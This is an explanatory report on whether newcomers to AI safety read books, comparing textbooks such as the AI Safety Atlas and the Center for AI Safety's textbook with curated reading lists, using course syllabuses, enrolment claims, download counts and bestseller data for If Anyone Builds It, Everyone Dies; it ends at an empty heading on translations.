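# Do newcomers to AI safety read books? The evidence on textbooks and other book-length treatments

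## The books, the alternatives and what counts as reading

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether people misuse it, lose control of it or build it to pursue the wrong goals. The field developed through blog posts, papers and talks, and its introductory courses still consist mostly of links to them. Several popular books have appeared since 2014, and two textbooks covering the whole subject have appeared since 2024. It is uncertain how many newcomers read any of these books. A newcomer here is someone who is learning about AI safety but has not yet done paid or published work in it.

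The answer matters most to the people who write and fund such books. In 2025, one textbook's team sought between €47,000 for six months and €183,000 for a year on Manifund, a website where projects ask for grants. The team listed as one risk that text might not be the best way to learn these ideas. A funder who could spend the same money on videos, discussion leaders or free copies would want to know whether people read the books.

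### The main books

- *Superintelligence* (2014): the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine far more capable than people would be hard to control and might take over the world to reach its goals.
- *Human Compatible* (2019): the computer scientist Stuart Russell's case against building machines that pursue fixed goals, with a proposal for what to build instead.
- *The Alignment Problem* (2020): the writer Brian Christian's account, based on interviews, of researchers who try to make machine learning systems follow human values.
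- *The Precipice* (2020): the philosopher Toby Ord's survey of threats to humanity's future, AI among them.
- The Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024): a textbook in eight chapters, free online and also in print, from a non-profit research organisation.
- *AI Safety Atlas*, by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024): a free online textbook in nine chapters from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA).
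- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025): a short book for the general public, and a bestseller, arguing that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction.

The list could also include *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on possible futures with AI, which the Center for AI Safety recommends in *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*.

The two textbooks differ in audience and technical depth. The Center for AI Safety announced its textbook in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) as a book for people with no technical knowledge of AI, drawing on engineering, economics, game theory and international relations. The Atlas team aims its book, which runs to more than 600 pages, at readers who might become researchers or engineers. The team points out on Manifund that the Center's book covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability (the study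 of what goes on inside a model) in a single subsection, and that the Atlas treats them in far more technical depth.

### What people read instead

Most courses teach from a curated reading list, a selection of papers, posts, chapters and videos by different authors, arranged by week or topic. The best-known lists come from BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic start-up that runs free online courses. On the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course, it calls its courses the main entry point into the field and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. This is its own description, but no rival course provider covered here makes a comparable claim.

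 The comparison with rivals should carry no weight, since it rests on no survey of other providers.

The technical course takes 30 hours over six units. For each unit, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing, then meet about eight others online for two hours. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* has six core items, none of them a book, which together take an hour and fifty minutes, or about 18 minutes each. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, from an alignment course, has seven core items and twenty optional ones, among them a piece from *Superintelligence* on instrumental convergence (the idea that very different goals would lead a machine to seek the same things, such as resources). At two minutes a page, the Atlas would take twenty hours to read, more than the twelve to eighteen that the whole technical course allows for reading and writing.

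BlueDot Impact (2026) lets local groups reuse its curricula without asking, so its choices can set the reading for many introductory fellowships. These are courses of several weeks, often run by student groups, where a facilitator leads small discussions of set readings. Some groups ask for even less reading time. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, which leaves little room for a book.

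Outside courses, newcomers find posts on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning well that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, according to the EA Forum. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement about using evidence to do the most good. Many people entered AI safety through EA, especially before 2023. For people studying alone, AISafety.info keeps a list of introductions, mostly articles and posts. Newcomers can also turn to research papers, YouTube channels such as Rational Animations, and podcasts, including one on which BlueDot Impact publishes course readings as audio.

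### Hard cases

A book-length treatment is a single continuous work, in print or online, that is long enough to be a book and that its authors intend people to read in order. The popular books easily meet this definition, but other works that are important to the field do not.

Yudkowsky's "Sequences" began as several hundred essays on two blogs between 2006 and 2009. The essays linked to one another, and readers complained that they had no obvious order. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, edited about 340 of them into an ebook. MIRI's *Rationality* (2015) presents it as a "long-form introduction" to the ideas behind the institute and parts of the EA movement. Only the ebook is book-length, but people call both versions "the Sequences", so someone who reports having read them may have read 600,000 words in order or a dozen posts over several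 years. Most of the essays are about reasoning, with AI as one topic among many.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a novel of more than 660,000 words that Yudkowsky published online in 122 chapters between 2010 and 2015. Its length and continuous plot make it a book, but it teaches scientific method and cognitive science through fiction and is not a treatment of AI safety. If a researcher names it as an early influence, that is evidence that a long work can draw people in, but not evidence of whether they read books on AI safety.

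It is hard to decide what counts as reading a web textbook, because people use them in different ways. The Center for AI Safety's site divides its book into short numbered sections, each with its own link. Grey and colleagues wrote the Atlas so that the opening chapters on capabilities, risks and strategies prepare the reader for the later ones, but in their first application on Manifund they also recommended single chapters as preparation for specialist programmes. The Atlas is a book in either case, and someone who reads one chapter has read part of it. People can also use the Atlas without reading it, because CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* page offers courses, guides and videos along with the text. One supporter who commented on the 2025 application had attended three presentations by the lead author, Markov Grey, but had not spent much time with the text. Another planned to teach from chapter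 2 without having read the whole book.

Courses also assign parts of books. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* governance podcast include "Rogue AIs", a section of the Center for AI Safety's textbook, along with government reports and articles. This counts as adoption, which means a course organiser's decision to assign a book or part of one. But participants get the section as one item on a curated reading list, and can finish it without reading the rest of the book.

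### From published to influential

People can drop out at every step between a book's publication and its influence on them. The table lists these steps and the evidence on each.

| Step | What has happened | Usual evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | A newcomer could get the text | Publishers' pages, websites | Whether anyone wants it |
| Assigned | An organiser has put it on a course | Syllabuses and curricula | Whether participants look at it |
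| Obtained | A person has a copy or access to one | Sales, downloads, free copies sent out | Whether they open it |
| Opened | A person has read some of it | Page visits, e-reader records | How far they got |
| Finished | A person has read to the end | E-reader records, readers' own answers | Whether it changed anything |
| Remembered as an influence | A person credits the book | Surveys, interviews, memoirs | Whether they would have entered the field anyway |

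People can skip steps before reading a book. Most buyers of a bestseller were never assigned it, and anyone can open a web textbook in a browser without downloading it. A page visit is weak evidence of reading, since it may last only three seconds.

Producers usually report reach, the number of people they count as having had access to a text. In its 2025 application, the Atlas team wrote that more than 400 students had "adopted" its materials, which is roughly the number of people that the programmes it listed enrol each year. But it was the programmes' organisers who adopted the materials, and enrolment figures do not show what the students did with the chapters.

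Data on books in general suggest that many people don't finish the books they get. The analytics company Jellybooks gives people free e-books, often before publication, and asks them to click a link in the file that uploads a record of when they read and how far they got. FlowingData's *How people read books* (2016) charts this data and shows that readers drop off quickly in the early chapters, while those who get past that point tend to carry on. These readers paid nothing and agreed to share their data, so buyers may behave differently. The Scholarly Kitchen (2015), a blog on academic publishing, similarly concluded from the e-reader company Kobo's records that people read some books and only sample many others.

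A more famous figure is much weaker evidence. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg looked at where the most highlighted passages fell in popular Kindle books, guessing that readers who stopped highlighting had probably stopped reading, though a reader may finish a book without marking anything after the introduction. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* came last, with a score of 2.4 per cent, as The Independent reported in *The books many start but few finish*. Ellenberg had said that the method was unscientific and meant as entertainment, but people repeated the result as fact, as The Conversation recounts in *Is Piketty's Capital in the Twenty-First Century really the most unread bestseller?*

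A high count at one step implies little about the next. Suppose 10,000 people own a bestseller and 5 per cent of them finish it, while 1,000 people own a textbook and 60 per cent finish it. The bestseller then has 500 complete readers and the textbook has 600, but sales figures alone would rank the bestseller first. Nor does finishing a book reliably indicate that it influenced the reader, since somebody may enter the field because of one chapter, or read every page and go back to their old job.

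Surveys of people already in the field have a different weakness, because they leave out readers who never entered it. If 30 of 100 researchers credit a book with influencing them, the survey does not show what share of the book's readers became researchers. It could be 30 in 300 or 30 in 100,000. The answers are also self-reports, so respondents may misremember or try to please whoever is asking. The surveys may also suffer from non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. For instance, readers may be more willing to fill in a form about reading.

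### Compete, complement or bypass

Books compete with reading lists and posts if people or courses make room for one by cutting the other. Competition would show up as courses dropping links when they adopted a textbook, and as participants with a free choice seldom using both the book and the list. The Atlas team hoped for something like this in its first application on Manifund. It wanted BlueDot Impact's course to adopt its text, and it reported that independent groups in Germany and Russia were already using a draft in preference to the existing curriculum.

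Books and posts complement each other if reading one makes a person more likely to read, finish or understand the other. The clearest evidence would come from giving a book to some course applicants at random and checking whether they later got further through the reading list than the rest. Finding that book readers had also read more posts would not be enough, because keen people read more of everything. By 2025 the Atlas team was describing its work as a complement to BlueDot Impact's, saying that BlueDot selects existing explanations while the Atlas supplies new ones. That reasonably describes what the two organisations produce, but it is not evidence about what their readers do.

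Newcomers may bypass books, entering the field without opening one. If so, syllabuses would contain few books, recent entrants would credit courses, posts or friends, and people would use reading lists about as much after a new textbook came out as before. High sales would not rule this out, because the buyers might be members of the public with no plans to work on AI safety.

The answer may well differ from book to book. A textbook can take time away from a reading list during the eight weeks of a fellowship, whereas a participant may have applied because of a popular book they read the year before.

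## Which courses and fellowships assign books

Some courses assign a whole textbook on AI safety, but in nearly all the known cases, the textbook's makers either run the course or name it as one that uses the book. Other university courses mostly assign research papers, and the best-known fellowships assign short articles and videos.

The makers report how many people enrolled on courses that used their book, which is a measure of its reach. A syllabus shows what one organiser set each week, but usually not how many people took the course.

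### Student numbers for the *AI Safety Atlas*

In its 2025 Manifund application, the Atlas team reported more than 400 students in six months. ML4Good, which runs short intensive bootcamps, accounted for 250 a year. Courses at the French universities ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay accounted for about 100 a year. AI Safety Collab, an eight-week course that local groups in several countries run jointly, had about 80 students, and a group at the University of British Columbia had 30 to 50.

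These figures add up to 460 to 480, but the two largest cover a year. If ML4Good spread its places evenly over the year, about 125 would fall within six months, and the total would be 335 to 355, even counting everyone from the other programmes. Bootcamps may cluster in one half of the year, so the team's total could still be right.

CeSIA's *Impact*, a later web page, gives larger totals, with more than 1,000 students "directly reached", more than 550 a year through AI safety groups and about 150 a year at universities. The page probably dates from around the middle of 2025, since it describes an Indian course as starting then. The table separates the counts behind these totals.

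| Who | Number | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 250 | One year | Manifund, CeSIA |
| ENS Ulm and Paris-Saclay | About 100 | One year | Manifund, CeSIA |
| UBC | 30 to 50 | One cohort | Manifund, CeSIA |
| AI Safety Collab | About 80 | Period not given | Manifund |
| AI Safety Collab | More than 300 | One quarter of 2025 | CeSIA |
| AI Safety Collab | More than 1,000 | Expected growth | CeSIA |
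| All students | More than 1,000 | Probably a running total | CeSIA |
| Independent readers | 7,300 | Yearly projection from website data | CeSIA |

The 550 "annual" students are ML4Good's 250 a year plus the 300 whom AI Safety Collab had in a single quarter. The university figure likewise combines a year at ENS with one cohort at UBC. The two figures add up to 700, so the total of more than 1,000 must include something else, most likely students from earlier years. The numbers for ML4Good, ENS and UBC are the same in both documents, so all the visible growth comes from AI Safety Collab.

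That growth is also uncertain. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, a list of programmes that use the Atlas, gives 236 participants in more than 30 countries for AI Safety Collab's "record-breaking" cohort, fewer than the 300 on the other page. Either the cohort of 236 came first, or the two pages count different things, such as places offered and people who started. A fair estimate from the makers' own figures is that courses using the Atlas enrolled about 700 people a year in 2025. Neither page gives a student total for 2026, though CeSIA lists AI Safety Collab and its Hungarian partner as active.

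The same list names 31 completed courses, 15 of which are ML4Good bootcamps. Five others were local branches of AI Safety Collab, which also has three entries of its own, so a total across all the entries could count some participants twice. A few of the courses used drafts from before the book was called the Atlas.

The ENS course, which appears twice on the list and belongs to a master's programme, is the only one that is clearly part of a degree. Jeanne Salle, a contributing author of the Atlas, teaches AI safety at ENS Ulm. UBC's programme, which CeSIA counts under universities, is a seven-week reading group. The list therefore contains no clear case of a lecturer without ties to the Atlas choosing it for a degree course.

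Repeat use is better evidence that organisers like the book, because they have already watched one group of students work with it, whereas a first-time adopter may only have skimmed it. The team told Manifund that both UBC and AI Safety Collab had decided to use it again. CeSIA's certificates also come close to requiring the whole book, since participants must usually attend at least 80 per cent of sessions, read the textbook, join in discussions and submit a final project. Each provider sets its own version of these rules, and the reading requirement doesn't prove that participants read the book.

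### The Center for AI Safety's textbook

The Center is the largest known user of its own textbook. Its programme manager, Smith (2025), told a mailing list on 27 June 2025, in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, that the Center had taught more than 500 students with the book through its virtual course. This is a running total, so it can't be compared directly with the Atlas's yearly figures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects*, the course had a spring and a summer cohort in 2025, and participants spent the last four weeks on projects. Because the Center wrote the book and runs the course, the 500 students are evidence of the book's reach but not of demand from other teachers.

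The Center for AI Safety also offers a free Coursera course, which is an abridged and updated version of the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do, the main risks and how to govern them. The textbook's site gives no enrolment figure for the course. High enrolment would be weak evidence that people read the book, since they can take the course without opening it. The Center presumably abridged the textbook because it expected many learners to want something shorter.

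Outside the Center, the book is mainly suggested reading. *Mathematics for AI Safety* (Liokumovich, 2026), a graduate course at the Fields Institute in Toronto with room for 60 students, lists it under suggested readings, next to the curriculum of a training programme called the Iliad Intensive. Penn AI recommends it to undergraduates and master's students in a list of resources for beginners. BlueDot Impact's governance readings include one section of it. None of these requires reading the whole book.

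A researcher can also endorse a textbook without teaching from it. Smith's message lists Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, among the researchers who endorse the book. Yet *CS 2881R*, his graduate course on AI safety, lists papers, reports and blog posts but no textbook (Barak, 2025). For the class on how companies train language models, it lists 15 items and marks five as reading to do beforehand.

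### Nine university courses

The makers' accounts can be checked against syllabuses. The nine courses below are all about AI safety or alignment, ran in 2025 or 2026, and have a public page in English. They are a convenience sample, found through web searches rather than drawn at random. The sample excludes the ENS course because CeSIA advertises it as a user of the Atlas, so including it would bias the count.

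No course in the sample clearly requires a whole book or assigns a chapter of one. Niekum (2026) tells students in *CS 690S*, an alignment course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, that there will be no textbook, and usually sets two readings for each class. Stanford (2025) says CS120, its undergraduate course on AI safety, builds mainly on technical research papers, with some news articles. In *COS 598A* at Princeton, students debate papers they choose from long lists (Henderson, 2025); the list for the week on interpretability has 32 items. In *LLM safety* at Saarland University in Germany, students present one or two papers in each session (Du, 2025).

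It is unclear from public information whether three courses assign books, so they don't count as evidence either way. *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025), at the University of California San Diego, sets weekly readings and gives 5 per cent of the grade for a log of them, but the course overview mentions no textbook. The five-day Oxford course described in *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) and the Indian course described in IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) have public lists of topics but no public reading lists.

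| Course | Country and term | Use of books | What students read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liokumovich, Toronto | Canada, autumn 2026 | Optional textbook | Another curriculum and lecture notes, also optional |
| Stanford, CS120 | US, autumn 2025 | None | Mainly papers, some news articles |
| Niekum, Massachusetts | US, spring 2026 | None | Usually two readings a class |
| Barak, Harvard | US, autumn 2025 | None | Papers, reports and posts |
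| Henderson, Princeton | US, spring 2025 | None | Papers chosen from lists |
| Du, Saarland | Germany, winter 2025–26 | None | One or two papers a session |
| Wang, San Diego | US, autumn 2025 | Unclear | Weekly readings |
| Barez, Oxford | UK, October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| IIT Kharagpur | India, spring 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Of the six courses with a clear answer, five use no book and one suggests a book. Six is too few to estimate how common books are. Even if the six were a random sample, finding no required book among them would be compatible with up to 39 per cent of all courses requiring one, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The sample is also far from random, since five of the nine courses are American and it misses courses whose materials require a university login.

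The result is also hard to generalize because most of the nine are advanced courses in computer science or mathematics, where seminars often assign papers whatever the subject. The sample suggests that AI safety textbooks have not changed that habit. It is weaker evidence about first courses for students with no technical background, the audience for whom the Center wrote its book.

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a paper from the large AI conference AAAI, is the closest thing to a published survey of the field's curricula. It reviews public course pages from five American university courses, BlueDot Impact and several Japanese programmes, and describes this survey as "illustrative rather than exhaustive". The university courses tended to teach how models work and the main ideas in safety, and to give students practice at testing systems for failures. The Japanese courses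 focused more on ethics and general literacy.

Tan and colleagues sorted courses by level, orientation, teaching format and amount of technical practice, but did not record which texts the courses used, so their survey can't confirm or contradict the count above. They also describe their own seven-week course in Japan, which had 35 students in 2024. For work outside class, they mention reading notes and suggested articles and blogs, but no textbook.

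### Books in neighbouring subjects

Lecturers in nearby subjects assign parts of books, but seldom books on AI safety. *Topics in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Stuart, 2026), a course at the University of York, makes the introduction to Russell and Norvig's general AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, essential reading in the second week. Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) assigns three chapters of *Fairness and Machine Learning* and the prologue of *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and prosperity, within the first two weeks. It uses long online essays to cover the debate over extreme risks. The opening class requires 132 pages, 71 of them from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and students who can read that much for one class could read several chapters of a book.

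In a data science course, *Lectures* (Freire, 2026) lists *The Alignment Problem* among eight readings for a single class on long-term safety. Few students would finish a book and seven other items for one class, so this is better understood as a recommendation. The list also includes a TED talk by Stuart Russell and the Center for AI Safety's website, but not Russell's book *Human Compatible* or the center's textbook. At Syracuse University, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Reilly, 2026) requires no books and recommends one, a collection on the philosophy of mind.

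Philosophers may be the most likely to assign the popular books on AI and existential risk. Courses that use these books usually assign a few chapters at a time. The announcement *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023) describes an undergraduate philosophy seminar that assigned the introduction and first two chapters of *The Precipice* in its first week. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, supported the course with a grant. More recently, *AI & Philosophy Readings for Undergraduate Courses*, a list on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, suggested part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a reading on existential risk, though the list may not have led any course to assign it.

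### BlueDot Impact and the student groups

Introductory fellowships have less time for books than universities do. Of the two BlueDot Impact units described earlier, one has no book among its core items and the other includes an extract from *Superintelligence*. These two units don't cover all of BlueDot's courses, but participants have only two to three hours per unit for reading and writing, which is too little for a whole book.

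Student groups often ask for less, and MIT AI Alignment sets no work outside its meetings. The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025) divides each two-hour meeting into about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion, and anything beyond that is optional. This lets the organisers see that people are reading, but an hour a week is only enough for two or three articles, or one chapter.

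BASIS, another student group, runs a policy fellowship that opens with two short introductions to AI safety, which participants don't have to read before the first meeting. The next week begins with a video on neural networks, and participants only need to watch the first twelve and a half minutes. None of these opening items is a book or a chapter.

Only some of these programmes have time for a whole textbook. The Atlas takes about twenty hours to read. Over AI Safety Collab's eight weeks, that would be two and a half hours a week, about what BlueDot asks of its participants. Over the seven sessions of the ENS course, it would be nearly three hours per session, which is ordinary for a master's course. At Brown's pace, the book would take twenty meetings. A programme that expects homework can therefore fit in the Atlas, but one that promises no homework would have to pick a few chapters.

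### Why organisers choose lists

Organisers rarely explain why they don't assign a textbook. Niekum rules one out without giving a reason, and most of the others don't raise the subject. But they describe what they want from readings, and several of their aims favour a reading list over a textbook.

AI Safety USC tells participants in its introductory programme that it prioritises short readings and supplies discussion questions to guide them. It covers both alignment and governance in one curriculum, and warns that people who already know more about one may find the other less interesting. For a mixed group like this, an organiser can choose an easy article on one topic and a harder one on another, whereas a book tends to stay at one level.

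Organisers also want to change the readings as the field changes. AI Safety USC sometimes adjusts its curriculum while a group is running. Persily and colleagues reserve the right to revise their list until two weeks before a lecture, and Liokumovich warns that the contents may change because the field is developing so fast. Revising a textbook takes much longer than the few minutes needed to replace a link. The Atlas team told Manifund that upgrading one section takes at least 20 hours and that each chapter has three to five sections, so upgrading nine chapters would take at least 540 to 900 hours.

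The team admitted that keeping up with the literature had become harder, and it had begun using AI tools to help. Better tools may since have made this easier. The difficulty of keeping up still seems the strongest practical reason to prefer a list to a book, at least for topics such as evaluations, where a chapter can be out of date within a year. It is a much weaker reason for basic ideas such as reward misspecification (giving a system a goal that fails to capture what its designers want), which has changed far less.

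University lecturers often also want to teach students to do research. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* describes a seminar in which students learned to replicate important safety papers and then produced their own research. Niekum's students write a critique of each reading, covering how it differs from earlier work, a strength, a weakness, and an idea for a follow-up. Henderson's students argue for and against a paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference, and the audience scores it before and after the debate. These exercises would not work well with a textbook chapter, which usually summarises other people's results. A lecturer could still set a chapter as background, as Liokumovich does, but papers would remain the main reading.

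Some lecturers had no suitable book to assign. *About This Course* (2024), the page for a graduate alignment course taught that winter, explains that the literature is not easy for newcomers. The instructor planned to use papers like those at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where possible, and to lecture on topics that nobody had yet organised in a form accessible to AI researchers. A good textbook could fill that gap, and the two main ones appeared the same year. If a lack of books had been the main obstacle, more of the courses from 2025 and 2026 should have adopted one. The small sample above gives little sign of this, though lecturers may take several years to notice and trust a new textbook.

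A reading list can also include authors who disagree with one another. Persily and colleagues, for example, pair *AI 2027* with an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology. A textbook can describe both positions fairly, but students would then get both from the same writer. AI Safety USC wants participants to form their own views about AI risk rather than defer to others. It doesn't present this as an argument against textbooks, but forming your own view is easier when you read several authors who disagree.

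Finally, lists are easy to copy. BASIS adapted its curriculum from one by Harvard's student group, and BlueDot lets anyone reuse its own. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes an alternative meant to do more than copy BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, which suggests that copying it was the obvious choice. The plan for the course still included recommending BlueDot's course to students near the end of the semester.

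People who learned AI safety from posts and papers will tend to suggest more of them for new reading lists. In *Call for suggestions*, an instructor asked forum readers what an AI safety course should cover. One reply proposed a paper on how long a task AI systems can complete, a set of research project proposals, *AI 2027* and several similar items, but no book. If many lists are compiled this way, the absence of books may partly reflect what earlier entrants read, rather than a judgement that books teach badly.

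In its first application on Manifund, the Atlas team argued that lists of links to posts and papers make it hard to learn the subject coherently, because the pieces vary so much in style and technical depth. The team's 2025 application cites a review in which facilitators from 13 university groups asked for discussion guides, PDFs and printed copies. The Center for AI Safety already offers teachers lecture slides, and CeSIA offers facilitation guides. Such materials may matter as much as the quality of the book to a student volunteer who has to run a meeting every week.

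## Sales, downloads, page visits and translations

Course enrolments leave out people who read on their own, so the main evidence about them comes from sales, downloads and page visits. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has probably sold tens of thousands of copies, and the Atlas team projects 7,300 independent readers a year. There is no known total for the Center for AI Safety's textbook. None of these figures separates newcomers from everyone else.

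### What each count records

| Count | What adds to it | Why it differs from the number of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sold | Someone buys a copy | A copy can have several readers or none |
| Bestseller rank | The book outsells others in its category that week | The rank depends on what else is on sale |
| Downloads | Someone saves a file | People download twice, or read online instead |
| Site visitors | A browser opens a page | One person with two devices can count twice |
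| Goodreads shelves | A member lists the book as wanted, started or read | Members report on themselves, and most readers are not members |
| Ratings | A user awards stars | Users can rate a book they haven't finished |
| Translations | A publisher brings out an edition | Publishers decide before they know how many people will buy it |
| Citations | An author lists the work as a source | Authors can cite a book after reading one page |

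Goodreads, a website where members list and rate books, comes closest to measuring how many people finish a book, because its "read" shelf is for books that members say they have finished. The "want to read" shelf is for books they haven't started, so a figure that combines the shelves includes people who may never open the book.

Citations are the weakest evidence about newcomers, who by definition have not yet published in the field. They can also be hard to add up. The Center for AI Safety asks people to cite its textbook as a 2024 book, while the Directory of Open Access Books dates it to 2025 and lists different ISBNs. A free version has been on a preprint server since November 2024. A database that treats these as separate works will split the citations between them.

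### The textbooks

The Center for AI Safety offers its textbook free on a website, in print from the publisher Taylor & Francis and as an audiobook on Spotify. Readers can also get a free PDF from the preprint server, where it went up on 1 November 2024, or from OAPEN, an online library of open-access books. A complete count would have to cover all these channels and count each person only once.

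The only known download figure for any of these books is 120, for the Center for AI Safety textbook. It comes from Unglue.it, a site that helps people find free e-books, and covers downloads up to October 2025. All 120 came through Unglue.it's link to the PDF at OAPEN, so the figure leaves out anyone who went to OAPEN directly or read the book on its own website. The Center's virtual course alone had taught more than 500 students by then, so 120 clearly isn't an estimate of the book's readership.

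OAPEN's count would be more useful, but the directory record that links to OAPEN's copy of the Center for AI Safety textbook has no usage figures. Taylor & Francis splits the book into eight chapter files, so a download count from the publisher would be hard to interpret. For example, 8,000 chapter downloads could come from 1,000 people who each downloaded the whole book or from 8,000 who each downloaded one chapter.

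The Center probably has better data than it has released. According to a notice on the textbook's website, the site uses cookies to find out which pages people use most. Visits to each section would show roughly where people stop reading, though someone who downloads the PDF would be recorded only on the first page.

CeSIA says its projection of 7,300 for the Atlas, which is based on site analytics, covers "independent learners and students", so it may include some people who opened the chapters for a course. Adding it to the roughly 700 course participants a year could count those people twice.

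CeSIA does not explain how it made the projection. The 7,300 figure equals 20 people a day for 365 days, so the team may have multiplied a daily average by the length of a year. That method would count people again on each day they returned. Someone who read the Atlas for an hour a day and finished it in about 20 days would add 20 to the total. At that pace, 365 people who each read the whole book would produce the same total as 7,300 people who each looked at it once. The actual readership is probably much closer to the second case, since most visitors to any website leave quickly. But the arithmetic may be a coincidence, and the team could have used a method that recognises returning visitors.

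The team also collects ratings for each chapter. In its 2025 application on Manifund, it reported an average of 4.2 out of 5 for newer chapters and 3.7 for older ones. Its target was 4.5 for how well readers feel they understand the material and how likely they are to recommend it. The team uses these ratings to help decide what to rewrite. The ratings come only from people who read far enough to have an opinion and then filled in a form, so they don't show how many others gave up.

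### Sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025. MIRI, where both authors work, reported that it reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list (MIRI, 2025). According to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, this was the combined print and e-book list, and the book was eighth among hardcovers. MIRI did not say how many copies were sold.

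US sales lists imply that *If Anyone Builds It* sold fewer than 9,217 hardcovers in its first week. The book was not among the ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers that Publishers Weekly (2025) listed for the week that ended on 20 September. The list used data from BookScan, a service run by the research firm Circana that tracks sales of printed books in the US. *History Matters*, by the historian David McCullough, was ninth. The next week's list, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), shows that McCullough's book had by then sold 15,205 copies, 5,988 of them in that second week, so it had sold 9,217 by the end of the first.

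*If Anyone Builds It* is also missing from the second list, which has 25 books. The last book on that list sold 3,694 copies. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore sold fewer than 13,000 hardcovers in its first two weeks through the American outlets that BookScan tracks. This assumes that BookScan classed it as hardcover nonfiction, which seems safe.

The book could rank eighth in the *New York Times* and still fall outside BookScan's top ten because the newspaper lists advice and how-to books separately. Five of BookScan's top ten that week were about self-help, diet or cooking, so eighth place in the *Times* would correspond to about thirteenth on BookScan's list. The thirteenth book on BookScan's list a week later sold 7,562 copies, so first-week sales of several thousand hardcovers would fit both lists.

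E-books, audiobooks and foreign sales come on top of this and can be large. For Britney Spears's memoir, Cader (2023) reported that BookScan tracked 418,000 hardcovers in the first week, while the publisher gave US sales of 1.1 million in all formats, 2.6 times as many. The same ratio would put first-week US sales of *If Anyone Builds It* below about 24,000. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because a celebrity memoir with an unusually popular audiobook is a poor model for a book about AI.

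The only figure for the first full year is a forecast from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In early 2026, *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* gave a 78 per cent chance that worldwide sales would fall between 20,000 and 99,999, and a 0.3 per cent chance that they would be lower. The market's "expected" figure of 201,991 copies is misleading because it averages over all the possibilities, and a combined 2 per cent chance of more than a million copies pulls it far above the most likely range. That range fits the launch figures reasonably well, but the bettors had no special access to the publisher's accounts.

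Tens of thousands of copies would be a success by the standards of most books. BookScan analyst Kristen McLean found that more than half of new titles from the ten largest American trade publishers sold fewer than 1,000 copies, according to Willison's *No, most books don't sell only a dozen copies*. Such sales would still be small next to those of the biggest books. Kamala Harris's memoir sold 170,124 hardcovers in the week when *If Anyone Builds It* was missing from the top 25. In November 2026, Joe Biden's memoir sold about 21,000 copies in its first week, which counted as a disappointment, according to Scripps News' *Sales for Biden memoir fall far short of books by Obama, Clinton* (2026).

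MIRI's accounts don't narrow the range much. The institute wrote in December 2025 that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income it brought in, but nobody can estimate sales from this without knowing what MIRI spent on publicity. The institute had not expected a profit and saw the book as a way to raise an alarm.

### Who made it a bestseller

Some of the early buyers were already in the field. Before publication, the EA Forum post *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* urged members to order early so that the book would rank higher. The post's author had already read the book and preferred it to *Life 3.0*, *The Alignment Problem* and *Human Compatible*, and many forum members also knew the subject. When the book made the list, the LessWrong post celebrated this as something the authors and much of the community had worked hard for.

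Neither post shows how many people ordered because of the campaign. If 2,000 did, they could have made up a quarter or more of first-week hardcover sales, and few of them would have been newcomers. Later sales would be better evidence than first-week sales of how many newcomers the book reached, because the organised support came mostly before and during the launch.

A high rank can still bring in new readers. One commenter on the LessWrong post questioned what the rank meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon. Another replied that bookshops take the list seriously when deciding what to stock. If that is right, insiders who preordered may have helped the book reach people who had never heard of the authors.

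By February 2026 the book by Yudkowsky and Soares had 78 ratings on the US Apple Books store, averaging 4.7 out of 5. These ratings can't be used to estimate how many copies were sold, because most buyers never rate a book and the share who do varies widely between shops and subjects.

The publicity almost certainly reached far more people than the book did. MIRI reported that the authors' interviews and other appearances had received millions of views, at least ten times the top of Manifold's likeliest range. A view may last only a few seconds and one person can account for many, so the difference in people reached is smaller than that. Rational Animations has since made a video inspired by the book's tenth chapter. A newcomer could learn the main argument from videos like these and have no reason to buy the book that prompted them.

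### Translations

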